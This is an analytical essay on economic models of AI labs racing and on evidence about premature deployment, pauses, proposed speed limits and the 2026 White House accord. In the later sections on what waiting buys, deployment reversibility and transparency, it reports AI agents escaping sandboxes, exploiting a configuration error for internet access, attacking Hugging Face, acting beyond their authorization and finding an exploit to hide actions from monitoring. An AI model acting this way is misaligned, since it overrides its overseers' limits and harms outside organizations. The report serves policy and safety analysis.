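Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. If the model's rates are yearly, the hazard in their example is 1 a year, so a disaster comes on average after about a year of further development. A firm's progress raises its own profit at a rate of 50% and lowers its rival's at 25%, and the discount rate is 10%. Per unit of current yearly profit, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, racing forever is worth 1.18, and stopping alone without the rival ever noticing is worth 0.74.

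If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at once. If the news is slow, a firm that stops first loses profit while the danger continues. If the delay averages more than 15 years, a firm doesn't gain by stopping when it expects its rival to race until the rival hears of the stop. Racing until disaster is then an equilibrium, although there are also equilibria in which the firms stop.

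A delay of 15 years is long when a disaster is expected within about a year. But a firm will accept poor odds of its rival noticing in time, because a successful stop is worth so much more than racing. The 15-year figure depends heavily on how patient the firms are. With a discount rate of 50%, endless racing becomes an equilibrium once the delay averages more than three years, because the firms have less reason to protect future profits.

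If news is quicker, each firm wants the other to stop first, since whoever stops second keeps a slightly better product. The firms then fight a short war of attrition, during which the technology passes the level where they would stop under perfect observation. When news is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

A firm may also doubt that its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh give each firm some chance of being a type that races whatever happens. In the same example, with an average delay of two years, every equilibrium is a race to disaster if each firm puts the chance that the other is rational below about 9%. If that chance is between about 9% and 17%, the firms may stop immediately or never. Above 17%, a firm is willing to stop first if it thinks its rival is too likely to hold out. At 50%, the chance that two rational firms race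 forever is at most about 4%.

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make two distrustful firms worse off. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than 2.3 years on average, both can stop at once in equilibrium. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they cannot. Each is tempted to keep developing until it confirms that the other has stopped, since the wait for news is short enough, and if both do this, neither stops. If news takes less than about seven months, restraint is possible again because one firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow soon.

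These results assume that the danger ends when development ends. If an advanced system remained dangerous as long as it existed, stopping would spare a firm only the further increase in danger. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a severe but constant hazard could not stop such a race, and that raising the hazard equally at every level would prolong it, because firms that already expect to lose everything have little left to protect.

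### Choosing a speed

Real developers can slow down without quitting, and their safety work continues while they do. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose any speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment. Safety, which stands for alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. When the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that may grow with the gap. Pausing removes this risk only once safety catches up. Pacing means developing at exactly speed g, so that capability never gets ahead of safety.

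A firm's profit grows at rate α times its own speed and shrinks at rate β times its rival's speed. A racing firm moves at speed 1 and a pacing firm at speed g. In one example, α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and the discount rate is 3. Profits then grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1 if both firms race and at half that rate if both pace. Racing together therefore adds 0.5 to the growth rate but exposes both firms to the risk of disaster. Two tied firms prefer pacing together if the hazard rate of disaster exceeds 0.5, which is (1 − g)(α − β).

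A firm that slows down alone gives up more than it would if both firms slowed. Its own growth falls by 2 × 1/2 = 1, and its rival's speed still reduces its profit. If the rival will race regardless, slowing from a lead is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α = 1. The two cutoffs divide the outcomes into three regimes. The hazard in the table is the "effective hazard," the constant rate at which racing would be worth as much as it is under the true risk.

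| Effective hazard | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing; permanent pacing from a tie is impossible |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing; racing everywhere is not an equilibrium |

(Values are per unit of current profit for two firms that start level on the safety threshold.)

In the middle row, both firms would be better off pacing, but they can remain stuck in a race because neither gains by slowing down alone. The older model of late joint adoption described earlier also has two such outcomes. The middle regime has width (1 − g)β, so it exists only because each firm's progress takes profit from the other. If β were zero, the cutoffs would coincide, and firms would never race when they would prefer that both slow down.

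Faster safety progress favors pacing because a firm that keeps pace with safety gives up less growth. At g = 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Greater patience and higher risk also favor pacing. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance from safety, a racing equilibrium can still exist even if safety advances almost as fast as capability.

The model's unit of time is arbitrary, so only the ratios between the figures matter. If the discount rate of 3 means 10% a year, one unit is 30 years and the cutoffs are 1.7% and 3.3% a year. If it means 100% a year, one unit is three years and the cutoffs are 17% and 33% a year. The discount rate must exceed the rate at which profits grow when both firms race. The model includes only the profits that a disaster would end, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to others would pace more readily.

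### When a leader lets its rival catch up

Two tied firms can pace side by side, but a leader that paces loses its lead, because the follower keeps racing until it draws level. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9, and the leader is exactly on the safety threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival, so it earns about 35% more. If the leader paces at half speed, the follower draws level after 0.2 units of time. If both then pace, the leader gets 0.370 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.345 for racing from the start. If the follower instead keeps racing and the leader joins in, the leader gets only 0.340. The leader therefore slows down only if it expects the follower to slow down once they are level.

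The follower has a reason to race even though it wants the leader to slow down. The further behind the follower is, the longer the leader must wait for the benefits of joint pacing, and the less willing the leader will be to slow down.

A large lead can therefore prevent pacing. If the hazard is 0.9 at any distance above safety, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead earns at least 2.4 times as much as the follower and would rather race forever than be caught. In the adoption game, a large advantage made it easier for the leader to wait, but here slowing down lets the follower close the gap. If the effective hazard is above 1, however, a leader on the safety threshold slows down however large its lead.

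It may also be too late for a pause to be worthwhile. Suppose two level firms are already 0.1 past the safety threshold and the hazard is again 0.9. To get back to the threshold, they would have to pause for 0.2 units of time while the danger continued and their profits did not grow, so they do better to keep racing. In this example, pausing is better only if safety can catch up within about 0.12 units of time, or 3.7 years at a discount rate of 10% a year.

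Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard rises steadily with distance above the threshold, a leader may do best to race for a short time, then pause while its rival and safety both catch up. The hazard is small just above the threshold, so the leader first profits from its lead.

### Capability that the rival cannot see

Firms often have more advanced models than those they have released. In the last part of their paper, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that capability becomes visible only after a fixed lag, when the firm deploys it, and produces neither profit nor risk until then. Two firms start out pacing and threaten to race if either is seen to cheat.

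A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival reacts. With g = 1/2, a reaction lag of one unit gives it a lead of half a unit of capability. The rival can race in response but cannot erase the lead, and the cheating firm earns higher profits until a disaster occurs. Pacing remains possible only if the lag is short enough.

| Hazard above the safety threshold | Longest lag at which firms can pace | If the discount rate is 10% a year | If it is 100% a year |
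|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | None | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 2.6 years | 3 months |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 18 years | 22 months |
| 1 or more | Any lag | Any lag | Any lag |

(These limits follow from the authors' formula, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, and a hazard that is the same at any distance above safety.)

The lag matters only when the hazard is at least 0.5 but below 1. Below 0.5, firms would race even if they could see all of each other's progress, and at 1 or above, a firm keeps pace with safety out of self-interest. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their research from within.

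The assumption that internal models create no risk makes hidden development look safer than it may be. If a model could cause a disaster before release, the cheating firm would face that risk sooner and have less to gain from its secret lead.

Transparency has opposite effects in different models because it reveals different things. In the one-shot race of Armstrong and colleagues, a team that knows a rival's capability knows how much risk it must take to win, and nobody can respond afterward. In the research race of Hopenhayn and Squintani, a visible improvement makes the rival more likely to patent immediately. In the model with paced speeds, a firm sees whether its rival has kept to the agreed pace and can respond to a breach by racing. Transparency helps here because the firms have an agreed restraint to protect.

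### The prize and the unpriced risk

These models explain when labs race but do not estimate how much faster racing labs move. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate this. It models three labs during a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every scientific domain. Each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power to spend on capability research. A disaster caused by any lab's system destroys all three labs' stakes. The labs compete for a prize, commercial leadership, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives earlier.

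In the baseline, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If every lab must follow the same research share, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, they finish in 69 months with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% risk and the three companies as inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development. The same example gives a 40% risk if outside assessors judge each company's safety, and Gan uses that figure to work out how much the safety researchers learn in a month. The model also assumes that computing power doubles every six months, labs discount the future at 3% a year, safety research gets 5% of computing power, and the prize makes up half of the industry's final value. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and sets how strongly the prize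 rewards speed to produce that share. The longer estimate, 69 months, follows from these choices.

Gan separates the forces behind the race by calculating how much risk a month's delay must remove before a lab accepts it. Under the common rule, the month must reduce the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%, the monthly cost of waiting for profits. Each of three racing labs counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so it requires three times the reduction, or 0.75%. Waiting also lowers its chance of winning the prize, which adds 7.5% to the required reduction. A racing lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by about 8.3%.

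The table shows what happens when Gan removes one force at a time. In the row without the unpriced risk, each lab counts all the hazard its own research adds. In the row without the prize, a lottery decides who wins.

| Forces present | Share of computing power for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize and unpriced risk | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
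| Unpriced risk only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the prize first cuts the risk by 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91% of the gap. If labs are first made to count all of their risk, removing the prize closes only the remaining 39%. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of its risk gives three times as much weight to any gain from speed, including a better chance at the prize. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for about 65% of the gap.

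Even this average depends on the assumptions. Gan fits the strength of the prize to explain whatever speed discounting and the unpriced risk do not, so any other motive the model leaves out would be counted as part of the prize. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the prize's average share would be 44%, and the unpriced risk would explain more than half. With a takeoff period shorter than about 13 months, no strength of the prize makes labs choose the assumed 50%. The size of the slowdown is therefore much less certain than its direction.

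Restraint by one lab reduces the risk much less than a rule for all. If only one lab adopts the common rule's research share, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Gan also finds that the White House accord of September 2026, which leaves each lab free to choose its speed, would not slow the race in this model.

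If every lab published its findings immediately, labs would slow to the speed set by the common rule, even without that rule. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the whole risk that its research adds to the shared technology. In practice, releases come with a delay, labs keep some research private, and publication also helps rivals abroad, whom the model leaves out.

### How many firms race

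In the adoption game of Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, a third or fourth rival does not make the first purchase happen earlier. When firms share a risk of disaster, however, each additional firm can make the race more dangerous. In Gan's model, a race between two labs takes about 28 months and has a 53% chance of catastrophe. With three labs it takes 18 months and the chance is 75%, and with four it takes under 15 months and the chance is 81%. Each extra lab adds competition for the prize and reduces the share of the total risk that every lab takes into account.

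That comparison gives each new lab its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Each firm splits its share between speed and safety. When more firms divide the same pool, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to cause disaster when it arrives.

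The model also has a critical number of firms. Below it, firms expect to gain from reaching AGI, and above it they race even though they expect AGI to harm them on balance. They do so because a firm that expects a rival to build AGI anyway faces the danger whether or not it takes part, and racing gives it a chance of the prize.

Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the expected arrival of AGI. Whether it raises or lowers the chance of disaster once AGI arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number, so a limit on computing power could lower this chance in one market and raise it in another. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that mergers, limits on resources, devices that let firms commit, and a cautious public competitor can each improve welfare in some settings.

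### Waiting to learn whether it is safe

In these models, more time makes the technology safer and may also let competitors learn whether it is dangerous at all. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, studies a race of this kind, in which countries compete to implement a risky technology and can learn more about it by waiting.

An invented example shows how a race can stop countries from waiting to learn whether a technology is safe. The technology has an 80% chance of being safe, in which case it is worth 100 to the first of two countries to use it, or 50 to each if they use it together. Otherwise, using it causes a disaster in which each country loses 300. A year of tests would show whether it is safe. If both wait, each expects about 36 today after discounting at 10%. A country that goes ahead alone expects 80 − 60 = 20, so waiting is an equilibrium.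 But if one country expects the other to go ahead immediately, it faces the same danger whether or not it joins in, and joining gives it a share of the benefits, so a race is an equilibrium too. If each country would lose only 100 in a disaster, going ahead alone would be worth 60 and neither would wait.

If testing a new machine could cause a disaster that harms both countries, each has little to gain from letting its rival test it first.

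### What cannot be undone, and who pays

The term "race" covers rather different choices in these models.

| Model | What each side chooses | What it cannot undo | Who bears the cost of haste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption game of 1985 | When to buy a machine | The purchase | The firm that buys early |
| One-shot AI race | How much safety to give up, or whether to race | Its single choice | Everyone, if the winner's system fails |
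| Development until a final stop | When to stop | The stop | Both firms, which lose their profits in a disaster |
| Development at a chosen speed | How fast to develop at each moment | The capability it has built | Both firms, even while they pause above the safety threshold |
| Labs dividing computing power | One research share for the whole takeoff period | That share | Every lab, though each counts only part of the risk |

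In the adoption game, irreversibility deters the follower from buying soon after the leader. In a race with a shared risk of disaster, if stopping is irreversible, a firm that sees its rival stop knows that the rival cannot overtake it later, so it can safely stop too. If firms can resume, a pause reassures the rival less, but it is also less risky for the firm that pauses, and the threat of resuming can deter the rival from resuming first.

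Tan's *The Suicide Region* is closer in form to the 1985 game. It models the race to AGI as a preemption game in continuous time in which the players' choices affect the risk of catastrophe. Tan starts from the observation that real options theory predicts delay when a technology is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up.

None of these models shows that a slower race would be slow enough for society. In the example of two firms that develop until they stop for good, the firms would jointly choose to stop when the hazard reached 10% a year. If a disaster did nine times as much harm to other people as to the firms, and those people gained nothing from the technology, the right stopping point would be 1%. The hazard starts at 2%, so the firms should never have begun.

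## Whether an eroding AI lead produces premature deployment

The models above take the firms' incentives as given, but whether AI companies face such incentives is an empirical question. The argument that a shrinking lead pushes them to deploy too early has five premises. Here, "deploy" covers a company's own use of a system as well as its release to the public.

1. The leader's advantage is small, and the leader expects it to shrink.
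2. Deploying first brings a gain that outlasts the lead.
3. Waiting would make deployment safer or better.
4. If the leader waited, a rival would go first, and the leader believes this.
5. Deployment is hard to reverse.

If all five conditions hold for a company, it will deploy earlier than it would if nobody could overtake it. If others bear part of the risk, it may also deploy earlier than is best for society.

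### How long a lead lasts

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back a model called Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has found gaps of a similar size. It estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months.

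These gaps are short compared with the nine or ten years the running example's leader needs to earn back its investment. They may understate the true leads, because Epoch compares public models, and companies often have stronger ones internally.

A lead might also grow. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. A company that got this help first might pull away from the rest. But Amodei also wrote that the process was starting across the industry, in which case rivals are speeding up too. If the help is about equally good everywhere, rivals close a capability gap of a given size sooner.

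### What being first is worth

A short lead creates little pressure to deploy early unless coming first brings a lasting advantage. Suppose the second company to deploy will earn 10 a year forever, which is worth 100 at an interest rate of 10%. The first earns 16 a year while its lead lasts and 10 a year after that, so a four-month lead is worth 2. In the accident race described earlier, where an accident harms only the company that causes it, the first developer deploys once the risk of an accident has fallen to the share of the prize it would lose by coming second. That share is about 2% with a four-month lead, but would be 37.5% if the first company earned 16 a year forever.

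The lasting gain could come from customers who stay, from recruits, or from influence over the rules. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its responsible practices, and that other companies took more interest in a practice after candidates cited it when turning them down. In his November 30 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that this works better for the leading company, but adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Much of the gain may therefore come from being near the front.

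Winning customers is a weaker reason to deploy early. If a comparable model that anyone can download arrives about three months later, buyers who care about price can switch, and research on first-mover advantage gives little reason to expect loyalty where technology changes quickly.

The strongest candidate for a first-mover advantage is AI that speeds up AI research, since a company can use a small lead in it to build a larger one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports some writers' view that the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the world, along with doubts about it. Some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived, and others point out that new ideas have to go through procurement and production before they have any effect.

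How much this premise matters depends on who would suffer from an accident. If a disaster would ruin both the leader and its rival, even a gain of 2 can start a race, for the reason given in the previous section.

### What waiting buys

Amodei says a slowdown made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks "an extra year or two" spent making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

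OpenAI's experience in September 2026 supports him on a small scale. It stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that the agents found unknown software flaws that let them "escape sandboxes, move between systems, and reach the live internet." OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on October 1.

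The delays companies have announced are much shorter than a year. In the accident model, safety work reduces risk at a rate of 0.5 a year. The table applies that rate, and one four times as fast, to several actual and proposed delays. Both rates are invented.

| Delay | Cut in the chance of an accident at a rate of 0.5 a year | At a rate of 2 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI's pause in September) | 1.5% | 6% |
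| 14 days (Anthropic's wait before using a new model to improve others) | 2% | 7% |
| 6 weeks (Anthropic's delay of its next training run) | 6% | 21% |
| 90 days (the longest initial wait that Amodei proposes for the law) | 12% | 39% |
| 1 year | 39% | 86% |

These are proportional cuts, so six weeks at the slower rate would lower a 20% chance of an accident to about 19%. The table understates the benefit of a pause used to fix a specific flaw, because closing one escape route can remove more risk in a week than general research does in months. It also counts each delay once, though delays before every new model would add up.

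One objection is that companies learn more from use than from waiting. A limited release shows how people misuse a system, much as the first purchase in Hoppe's model shows whether the machine works. This is a good reason to release in stages, but a weak reason to release a system early if it could do irreparable harm, because the company would learn of the danger only after the harm was done.

### Whether the rival would really move

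At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that a pause would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange.

The answers bear on the distinction between erosion and preemption. The earlier test for telling the two apart was whether a promise about timing would help. Hassabis and Amodei both said that a pause by their rivals would change what they wanted, which suggests that they see their situation as a game against opponents. However, they gave up nothing by saying so, and neither had to act on it.

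The four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei publishing his first essay on September 12, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he agreed with Amodei. But Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips AI developers need, did not see a need to slow down, and President Trump was skeptical. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, implied that the industry had no need to slow, according to an ETV Bharat report that month. In an August essay, he had called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals."

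China is the rival that American companies and officials cite most often. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." Rendall and colleagues reply that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking a race it might not win. If they are right, a leader that hurries for fear of China is like a firm in the running example that buys in year 9.2 to beat a rival that was never going to buy. China's intentions could change, though, and American companies would still fear one another even if China held back.

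A leader also has trouble correcting its beliefs about a rival. It learns of the rival's releases on the day they happen, but it cannot see what the rival is training or how the rival's engineers use unreleased models.

### Whether a company can take deployment back

A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but it cannot withdraw one whose weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) it has published, since anyone may have kept a copy. Even a model that stays on company servers has effects that last after it is switched off, because customers build products on it, competitors study its answers, and any damage it did remains.

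Internal use can be just as hard to reverse. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and the company has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Stopping the agents did not undo the intrusions. A company can pause a training run and resume it, as OpenAI did after 11 days, but it cannot reverse the theft of a finished model's weights. Anthropic gives this as one reason for improving security before its next run.

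In the adoption game, irreversibility deters the follower from buying soon after the leader. But an AI company that releases a model gives its rivals no reason to hold back, and they usually follow within months. For AI, irreversibility mostly makes mistakes worse and adds much less to the reward for going first.

The premises fare differently for each kind of activity.

| | Public release | Use inside the company | Training |
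|---|---|---|---|
| Leads are short and shrinking | Yes, by public measures | Probably, but rivals cannot see them | Probably, but rivals cannot see them |
| Going first brings a lasting gain | Doubtful if customers can switch | Plausible, if AI speeds up AI research | Only through later use of the model |
| Waiting lowers the risk | Yes, through testing and safeguards | Yes, through containment and monitoring | Yes, mainly through better security |
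| A rival would go first | Likely, and visible when it happens | Possible, and hard to check | Possible, and hard to check |
| The step is hard to reverse | Yes for published weights, partly for a hosted service | Yes, if a system escapes or does damage | No for the run, yes if the weights leak |

The argument is strongest for internal use, where the lasting gain is most plausible and the leader is least likely to learn that its fear is unfounded. It is weaker for releases, which most of the public record covers.

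### Decisions that look hurried

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The New York Times reported the following February that OpenAI executives had pushed the release through in about two weeks, partly for fear that a rival would launch a chatbot first. Of the well-known cases, this is the closest to preemption, because it has a reported motive. The release was hardly premature for OpenAI, since it made the company famous. Nobody knows what two or three more months of work would have prevented, so it is unclear whether the release was premature for society.

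Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that an employee had urged colleagues not to launch it. Bard is a poor example of preemption, because OpenAI had already launched a chatbot. In the running example, a firm that can no longer be first has no reason to hurry. Google did, probably because of business stealing, meaning that it stood to lose search customers for every month in which only OpenAI had a chatbot.

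In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its models for dangers, down from months. People who knew the process blamed competition. OpenAI said that automated testing had made the work more efficient. Both could be true, and the length of a test is a poor measure of its quality. To weigh the two explanations, an outsider would need to know whether testers had left out checks they considered important.

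Anthropic's February 2026 policy explicitly ties restraint to having a lead. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the adoption game with unequal firms, in which a leader that is far enough ahead can wait without being preempted. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos also fits, since by Amodei's account the company was several months ahead at the time.

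The policy does not show which pressure Anthropic was responding to. A company might write the same rule whether it expected its lead to erode whatever it did or expected a rival to speed up when it paused. Anthropic may also have had a more public-spirited reason, that a pause does little to reduce the danger if rivals will overtake the company that pauses. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint reduced risk about a quarter as much as a rule for all three labs did.

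### Decisions to hold back

Most of the evidence on the other side comes from the second half of 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August, after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, and moved resources to safety. OpenAI paused again in September for the 11 days already described. Late that month Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorization in internal tests.

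These decisions show that OpenAI will stop for some risks, which a company racing without limit would not do. But competition may still affect its decisions. Even in the accident race, developers wait for the risk to fall, so a racing company would also shelve a model it considered too risky and stop to repair a known hole. The effect of competition depends on how much risk OpenAI would have accepted without rivals, and we can't tell that from the pauses.

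Meta delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. In September, Zuckerberg cited the delay to support his view that the industry doesn't need a slowdown because a company can hold back a model by itself when it sees a problem. But a company under pressure from rivals will hold back for less time, and outsiders can see the delay but not whether competition shortened it.

Anthropic's latest delay is more informative, because no incident forced it. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company was delaying pretraining of its next model, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January at the earliest. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one prompted the decision. According to UA.News' *OpenAI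 and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

Tech Trenches raises several doubts. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. In October, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its filing to sell shares to the public, which listed safety measures among the things that could slow it relative to competitors. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something. But Anthropic kept releasing products, with new models on September 22 and November 9. Amodei says in a note that smaller internal research projects have continued and will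 make up part of the lost time.

The delay may also have cost little. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slowing down suits the labs financially, because each new generation costs far more than the last and investors can more easily see a path to profit if the companies spend less. UA.News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement. The company joined a major stock index the same day, which forces some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't measure what investors thought of the essay. Still, it is hard to argue that waiting hurt Anthropic's share price.

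Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones, according to an Axios report reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). A company that slows down to keep these employees is also responding to competition, in this case for staff.

The hospital study could separate preemption from other motives because many hospitals faced different numbers of rivals. There are only a few leading AI labs, and they all face the same rivals. The public record is also skewed, because labs announce their pauses and get credit for them, while shortened tests become known through leaks. A better test would compare a lab's plans before and after surprising news about a rival. If a lab repeatedly cut its testing after a competitor moved faster than expected, and lengthened it after a competitor's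 delay, preemption would be the most likely explanation. Outsiders would need dated internal schedules to check this.

### Giving the leader more room

If pressure from rivals causes premature deployment, a wider lead should ease that pressure. In the adoption game, a firm whose machine was 37.5% cheaper than its rival's bought on its own preferred date. Amodei wants the United States to seek safety coordination with China and also to "hold the line" on export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips.

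But a wider lead only gives the leader the chance to wait. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a large lead made a firm less willing to slow down, because slowing lets the rival catch up. Amodei also concedes in his second essay that "being ahead also accelerates the field." In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic, by racing to superintelligence in order to set a good example, induces others both to race and to copy its safety practices. He considers those practices far from adequate and the trade-off a poor one, especially since Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place.

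### Verified limits on speed

Amodei's main proposal is a federal law that would require companies to assess risks before training a new model, before using it internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models and could block dangerous ones. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with an employee's access, as bank supervisors do in some countries. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a substantially better model to help build the next one, and a regulator could lengthen the wait. Regulators could also stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless the safeguards matched. Amodei prefers this to limiting the computing power that companies may use to improve capabilities.

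The argument for a law is that a company that delays alone loses ground to its rivals. A 90-day wait could use up three quarters of a four-month lead if rivals carried on, but none of it if every lab waited. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the rule on its own, which is about what one would expect from a company that believes in the rule and also fears being overtaken.

In Gan's model, the effect of a slowdown depends heavily on its form and timing. Halving the share that labs devote to capability research lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. Labs at full speed cover the second half of the distance in the last three months, which contain three quarters of the danger. A 90-day wait would change little early on but could double the length of this most dangerous part.

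Enforcement is the harder problem. The 14-day rule exempts work on safety and security, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which research qualifies. An embedded evaluator could check those decisions. OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on the same day as Amodei's essay. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman want to cap how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and the cap would rise in steps as companies prove that their safeguards work. To track models' capabilities, OpenAI suggests publishing a measure of how accurately the models predict text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that labs calculate this measure differently, which makes comparison difficult. OpenAI did not say who would enforce the cap.

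A private agreement to slow down together might break the law, because competitors who jointly restrict output can count as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a slowdown would be legal. This legal risk is another reason the companies want the government to set the pace.

Supporters of international limits also want to make them enforceable. Fudenberg and Koh note that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the United States to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Hassabis has endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact under which humans would always control AI. The White House has taken a much smaller step by agreeing with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents.

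### Letting others see

Transparency could reduce companies' fear of being beaten by letting them confirm that a rival was holding back, and it could let outsiders tell whether a pause had taken place. Outside evaluators can also find what a company has missed. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research discovered an exploit that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes. Access for a single review was evidently not enough for that, which is a reason to give evaluators continuing access.

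The objection to disclosure is that it may spur a company's rivals on, as it does in some of the models. An evaluator who reports only whether a lab has kept to an agreed limit avoids most of this problem, but there must first be an agreed limit.

### The White House accord

No such limit exists in the United States. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describe four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks both, and an independent committee of the board reviews the audits and makes sure the company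 fixes any problems. The accord has no penalties, though President Trump called it "morally binding."

The signatories have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The audits could make a company's systems safer at any given speed, and having an auditor already inside the company would make a later limit easier to verify.

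But the accord sets no limit on speed, so it does not slow the race in Gan's model. Gan estimates that if every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall from 75% to about 54%. Adding a common rule on capability research would lower it to about 4%. These percentages depend on the assumptions discussed in the previous section, but the gap between 54% and 4% comes from the race itself, which extra safety work does not stop.

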